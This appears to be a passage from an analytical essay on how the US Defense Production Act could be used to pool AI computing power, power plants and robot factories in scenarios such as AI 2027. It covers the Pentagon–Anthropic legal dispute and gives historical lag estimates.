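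Whether the Act would have worked depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered. The Pentagon already had access to Claude, so it didn't need priority over other customers. If it had demanded the same model without the contractual limits, its lawyers could have argued that only the terms were changing and that the allocation power expressly covers "conditions". Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

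An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker notes that the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA believe they can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily supply. But Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to grant that power, and Commerce's rules normally let a company refuse such an order. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

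Anthropic could also have pointed to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law about court procedure, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position with the Defense Production Act. Retraining would also have raised a free speech question. The government may not be able to dictate a company's training decisions if they are like an editor's, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether they are.

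The Pentagon didn't carry out its threat to use the Act. Instead, on February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, with a six-month transition (Endrias and Rozenshtein 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*). Rozenshtein had observed two days earlier that it is difficult to treat a company as a security risk while claiming that the country needs its product badly enough to compel a sale.

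Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. It won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the government had not shown a security threat (TechSpot, *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*). Lin also called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

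Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

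Neither court decided what the Defense Production Act allows, but their reasoning would probably matter in a legal dispute over data centers. The Washington ruling suggests that some judges will defer to the Pentagon on what threatens national security. The California ruling suggests that an order aimed at a company that had criticized the administration could be ruled unlawful retaliation, even if the Act covered the computers.

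Senator Elizabeth Warren responded to the threat by warning that using the Act against American companies in this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that consensus would be a practical problem because the Act needs frequent renewal.

### How long the legal step could take

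If the companies cooperated, the legal step would probably take one to four weeks. A supplier has 10 working days to answer a DX order. Commerce's controls on mineral scrap took effect four weeks after Trump's determination in July 2026, and the order to Sable worked within days.

Companies that objected would probably comply under protest, because disobeying a Title I order is a crime. Bullock expects such a company to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The decision on that request would affect how fast the government could act more than the final ruling would. If the judge refused, the companies would have to keep obeying while the case went on, and the lawsuit might barely delay the government.

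If the judge suspended the order, the wait could last months. The steel seizure case of 1952 took 55 days from Truman's order to the Supreme Court's decision, which is about as fast as such a case can go. Anthropic waited 177 days after Hegseth's formal determination on March 3 for the California ruling and 206 days for the Washington one, and the litigation still isn't over. If the government lost in the end, OpenBrain would never get the computers.

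### How long the engineering could take

Copying the AI model to the new sites is the easy part. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the weights of one of OpenBrain's models at about 10 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could move in less than 15 minutes. But OpenBrain has closed many of its fast connections so that stealing the file would take more than three months. It would therefore have to set up a protected link to each new site or send the file on guarded drives.

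Getting the computers to work together is harder. OpenBrain's campuses are connected by billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable, which lets them operate almost as a single site. Its rivals' data centers would lack those links at first, so they couldn't easily join one huge training run. They could still run separate experiments or extra copies of a finished model. That would be valuable in the scenario, where OpenBrain's main bottleneck is computing power for experiments.

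The rivals may also use different chips. An AI company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips can't simply run it on another manufacturer's. In the scenario, DeepCent has to combine several kinds of chip, which makes its training code slow and prone to failure. It fixes most of this within a month or two with the help of a stolen AI model, and OpenBrain would have even better AI help.

Securing the data centers would probably take longest. Rivals' buildings might have weaker locks, networks and staff vetting than OpenBrain's, and AI can't speed up all the work of improving them. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly allow for this. In their scenario, American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power, but OpenBrain ends up with only 50% because the rest of the American share is in small clusters, has critical uses or would be too hard to secure.

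OpenBrain would also need the people who run the data centers. Title I doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government could order a company to provide computing but couldn't stop its engineers from quitting. In the slowdown ending, many of these engineers join OpenBrain. In a hostile transfer, OpenBrain might get the machines without the people who understand their recurring faults.

The table gives rough estimates of the time from the president's order. They assume that after the legal step, cooperative companies would need one to four weeks to get the first jobs running and two to six months to bring most of the capacity into secure use. They also assume that the engineering would take twice as long at companies that sue.

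| Situation | Legal step | First useful computing | Most of the capacity in secure use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cooperate | 1 to 4 weeks | 2 to 8 weeks | 2 to 7 months |
| Companies sue, but the order stays in force | 1 to 4 weeks | 3 to 12 weeks | 4 to 13 months |
| A court suspends the order, and the government later wins | 2 to 7 months | 2.5 to 9 months | 6 to 19 months |

The engineering figures are the least certain, because nobody has moved computing power between rival AI companies on this scale. A loose comparison is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In March 2026 the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems, and that work didn't involve taking over any data centers.

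By these estimates, OpenBrain could plausibly be using some of its rivals' computers by December 2027, a month after the president acts. A month looks too short to get nearly all of them into secure use, even if the companies are willing, unless AI greatly speeds up the security work.

Officials could do much of this work before an emergency. A standby contract for computing, like the toolmakers' trigger orders of the 1960s, could settle the price, the security standards and which customers would have to wait. A company that had already agreed on a price would have less reason to sue. The companies could also test a handover on a small cluster.

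## Estimating the lag for chips, power and robots in AI scenarios

An AI project that took over its rivals' data centers would get a one-time increase in computing power. To keep growing, it would need new chips, power plants and perhaps robots. The Act's record gives a rough way to estimate how long those would take to build.

### A procedure for estimating the lag

1. Find the section of the Act that the president used. A rated order can change a supplier's schedule within weeks, a section 303 determination still needs money and a contract, and a section 708 finding produces no goods by itself.
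2. Classify the job by what has to happen before the first usable unit exists: moving an order up a queue, converting a factory, adding a production line, building a plant or opening a mine. If the product needs more than one of these, use the slowest. An all-American glove needed a new chemical plant as well as a glove factory.
3. Take the measured range for that job from the table below.
4. Adjust it. Add about a year if Congress has not provided the money or the agency has not chosen a company. Move toward the slow end if the design is unproven, the site lacks permits, or a vital part comes from abroad. If nobody has promised to buy the output, allow for a serious chance that it never arrives.
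5. Estimate the speed-up separately, by asking when the goods would have arrived without the Act. GM took 157 days to deliver its ventilators, but the Act probably saved a few weeks at most.

### Measured lags by type of job

The table counts time from the invocation where there was a clear one, and otherwise from the award, except for the Korean War mines, where it counts from the passage of the Act. It includes the glove projects and two Army ammunition-parts plants of 1951, which did the same kind of work with other funding. It leaves out projects without reliable dates and those that won awards in 2025 or later and are still under way.

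| Job | Cases | Produced something | First delivery, where known | Full quantity or rate, where known | Failures and unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move up a queue | 4 | 4 | Days to a few weeks | 18 months for the armored trucks | HHS canceled most of the Philips ventilators |
| Convert a factory | 4 | 2 | 3 weeks for GM | About 5 months for GM and for Ford | Merck had no usable vaccine substance after 11 months; heat pump compressors are due after more than 5 years |
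| Add a line | 5 | 3 | 7 months to about 4 years | Probably 14 months or less for N95 masks | Two glove projects were unfinished after roughly 2.5 and 3.5 years |
| Build a plant | 8 | 4 | About 2 to 6 years | More than 6 years for beryllium | Colony shale, Lynas in Texas, Blue Star rubber and United Safety Technology gloves produced nothing |
| Open a mine | 9 | 3 | About 3 to 5 years | Unknown | One company went bankrupt and five have no output |

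Only 16 of the 30 cases had produced anything by the last known date. An estimate based only on the successes would be too optimistic, especially for plants and mines. The mine row may be too pessimistic, because most of the recent awards paid for studies and could not have produced metal by now.

These are also the uses of the Act that attracted attention. They exclude the Pentagon's 300,000 routine rated orders a year, most of which are presumably filled faster. Each row has only four to nine cases, so the ranges are a starting point and not probabilities.

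### What "AI 2027" assumes about factories

The factories in *AI 2027* come after superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at every kind of thinking. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China announce special economic zones in February 2028, where companies can build without the usual red tape. American factories make about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that buying and converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts doing this, and total robot production is projected to reach a million a month by mid-2028, including humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialized factory machines.

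Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending is slower, with the zones reaching a million robots a month at the end of 2028. On their own, the zones would double their output in about a year, but trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

The scenario uses the Defense Production Act only to gather existing computing power. Neither ending uses it to get the factories. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its stock, and other owners are eager to become partners.

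The step from 100,000 robots a month to a million may reflect the difference in weight between a robot and a car rather than an error. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms and a robot 80, and that a converted factory could produce half as much weight in robots as it did in cars. On those assumptions, factories that made 100,000 cars a month could make about 940,000 robots a month. But weight is a poor guide to how hard robots are to make, because their hands need many small motors, gears and sensors that a stamping press for car doors doesn't make.

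*AI 2027* bases its speed of industrial conversion on a comparison with the Second World War. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that a million superintelligences directing the work could convert industry about five times as fast as the wartime planners did, which they acknowledge would be faster than any past conversion. Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, gives the example of Willow Run, a bomber factory that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario supposes that superintelligence could do in one year what took the 1940s bureaucrats three. Alexander says he is skeptical of this.

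These figures don't quite agree. Five times as fast as Willow Run would be about seven months, Alexander's version is a year, and the slowdown ending allows roughly five months. Willow Run was a new factory, so it is a better comparison for building a plant than for converting one. It was fast even by wartime standards, with almost unlimited money and help from Ford's existing staff and factories.

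Kokotajlo made a different comparison in a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up*, calling the numbers "wild guesses". Output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. If robot makers started at 10,000 a month and followed the same path, they would reach 100,000 a month after one to two years and a million after another 3.3, or 4.3 to 5.3 years in all. At five times that speed, they would take 10 to 13 months. The race ending's schedule is therefore consistent with the scenario's assumptions about speed, but the slowdown ending's schedule is too fast unless robot makers start from a much higher output.

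### Two studies and a second scenario

Berg and Ho (2025) do rely on the Act in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* In their scenario, the government gathers the country's AI chips into one project and spends about $244 billion a year on it, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. By the end of 2027, the project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and train a model with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Running the chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

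The Act would help less with chips than with power. In *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. A rated order could make Nvidia, an American company, supply the government first from the chips it receives, but it could not make a factory in Taiwan produce more. Title III money could help pay for a new chip factory in the United States, but the starting estimate for building a plant is two to six years, too long for a project that needs chips by 2027.

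Berg and Ho also overstate what the Act allows. They propose taking electricity from power plants near the data center and write that the government can use the Act to requisition the means of generating it, but that authority lapsed in 1953. Officials would have to try a rated order or an allocation for the electricity and defend it in court.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI could do all human work, including physical work through robots. The estimate does not use the Act and starts instead from government tables that list what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Today a new factory is little use without workers to staff it. If factories could make the workers too, nearly all output could go into building more factories. Binder uses the tables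 to calculate how fast all the industries could then expand together, and finds that output would double about once a year, or in less than two years after allowing for construction time.

That rate applies to an already automated economy, and growth would start more slowly. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, total output would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a similar scale, a million robots a month, within a year of superintelligence. But Binder assumes no new technology and thinks the true pace would probably be faster.

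*AI 2040*, a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses economic zones as a restraint. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States, China and other countries confine AI-driven growth to zones that they all monitor, so that nobody can secretly build up an arsenal. Inspections would presumably take up some of the time companies saved on permits.

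### Power for a large data center

Suppose Congress renews Title I and officials place a rated order on January 1, 2027, for gas turbines to supply the 7.4-gigawatt project. Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. They expect government backing to shorten this, because developers already plan to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the Act could put the project's orders first. The lag would then depend on the project's place in the queue, though moving it to the front would take 84% of that capacity from other customers. Some of those turbines must already be on foundations elsewhere.

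In a discussion that Lawfare published, one speaker described GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, as "already sold out by 2030." The estimate below uses illustrative numbers. It assumes that a manufacturer can deliver 1 gigawatt of turbines a month and has 48 gigawatts on order, or four years' work. It also allows a month to place the order and 6 to 12 months to install and test the last turbine.

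| Situation | Last turbine delivered | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 56 months | 62 to 68 months |
| Rating, and no other rated orders | 8 months | 14 to 20 months |
| Rating, but half the orders ahead have one too | 32 months | 38 to 44 months |

In the best case, the first gigawatt would be running 8 to 14 months after the order, and full power would arrive between March and September 2028. That is too late for the end of 2027, but a data center can start operating with only part of its power.

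The best case also assumes a site that already has permits, a gas pipeline and transformers. Large transformers can take two years or more to get, so they could easily determine the completion date. If the site had no air permit or pipeline, the project would be more like building a plant, and the five-year figure would be a better guide.

The rating nominally saves four years, but the real saving would be smaller because a company with billions of dollars to spend could pay other buyers for their places in the queue. If it could get its last turbine in 24 months that way, the Act would save about 16 months. The rating would also make every customer behind the project wait more than seven months longer.

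### Robots from a converted car plant

The estimate below is for converting a plant that makes 20,000 cars a month to make 20,000 robots a month. It assumes the robot works in the laboratory but has never been mass-produced. GM's three weeks at Kokomo would be a suitable starting point only if there were already a proven robot, a working line to copy and suppliers ready to expand.

| Step | With ordinary management | With very capable AI |
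|---|---|---|
| Agree on a contract | 1 month | 1 week |
| Finish and test the design | 6 months | 2 months |
| Install tools and build lines for parts | 12 months | 6 months |
| Raise output to the full rate | 7 months | 4 months |
| Total | 26 months | About 12 months |

The seven-month estimate for raising output comes from the armored trucks. The 12-month estimate for tools is close to the upper limit for the N95 lines. The other estimates, including all those for AI, are guesses. As a check, the Korean War aircraft program took about 28 months to reach 1,000 planes a month.

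The lag could be shorter in *AI 2027*, where companies such as Tesla have already built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them by 2027. If that removed the design step and halved the time for tools and parts, the total would fall to 14 months with ordinary management and about 7 with AI. Seven months is close to the slowdown ending's schedule, but the estimate is for one plant. If a tenth of the car industry converted at the same time, every plant would need the same motors, gears and machine tools.

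The Act might add little here. OpenBrain could buy the plant with its own stock, so it wouldn't need Title III money. A priority rating on its machine tool orders could shorten the wait for them, perhaps by several months if toolmakers had full order books. The Pentagon could also use a rating to get the first robots, which it wants in the scenario.

### Would advanced AI break the pattern?

The best argument that an AI boom would shorten the lag is that it could remove much of what slowed past projects. Most of the 14 cases without output lacked a buyer, a good price, money or a permit. A booming AI economy would have eager buyers and far more money than Title III has ever had. Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagine AI phoning every supplier, tracking every part, and watching through cameras to tell each worker what to install. Robots could then relieve the shortage of workers, and each new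 factory could help build the next. Berg and Ho report that Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 would normally be impressive, which hints at what determined management can already do.

But the armored trucks also had plenty of money and urgency behind them, and they still took seven months to reach full production. Colossus is a weak precedent for factories, since xAI was assembling equipment that other companies had made. Berg and Ho doubt that power projects can speed up as much as computing clusters. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* makes the same point about robots, which would still need parts from factories even if AI's abilities "jumped overnight". A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a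 billion robots, because companies must build factories and win approvals.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much of the lag consists of work that AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the lag *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the new lag is

new lag = old lag × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If half of a 26-month project is design, planning and paperwork, AI that did that half instantly would still leave 13 months. To make the whole project five times as fast, AI would have to do 80% of it instantly, or 89% of it ten times as fast.

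AI would greatly shorten some of the lags in the Act's history. It could compare proposals and draft contracts, which might cut months from award lags like the 17 months for heat pumps, once Congress had provided the money. It could have spotted the Korean War schedules that called for parts no finished plane could use. It could also help engineers find faults like those that kept Union Oil's shale plant idle for three years, and train new workers faster than the glove companies did.

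AI would do less to speed up digging a mine shaft, casting and machining a large turbine, or testing whether a part lasts for years in use. Better simulations could replace some tests, and robots could work through the night, but it would take time to show that either was reliable. For the first factories after superintelligence, a lag about half the historical one seems a reasonable guess, and a fifth seems too optimistic. That guess could be badly wrong, because none of the 30 cases involved anything like superintelligence. Later factories could take less time, since robots would help to build them.

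AI could write the environmental study for a permit in days, but a regulator would still have to accept it and opponents could still sue. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* avoid these obstacles by waiving the rules. The Defense Production Act does not allow such waivers, so Congress would probably have to pass another law. Congress passed the original Act about two and a half months after the Korean War began, which is half the time that the scenario's slowdown ending allows for the whole industrial conversion.
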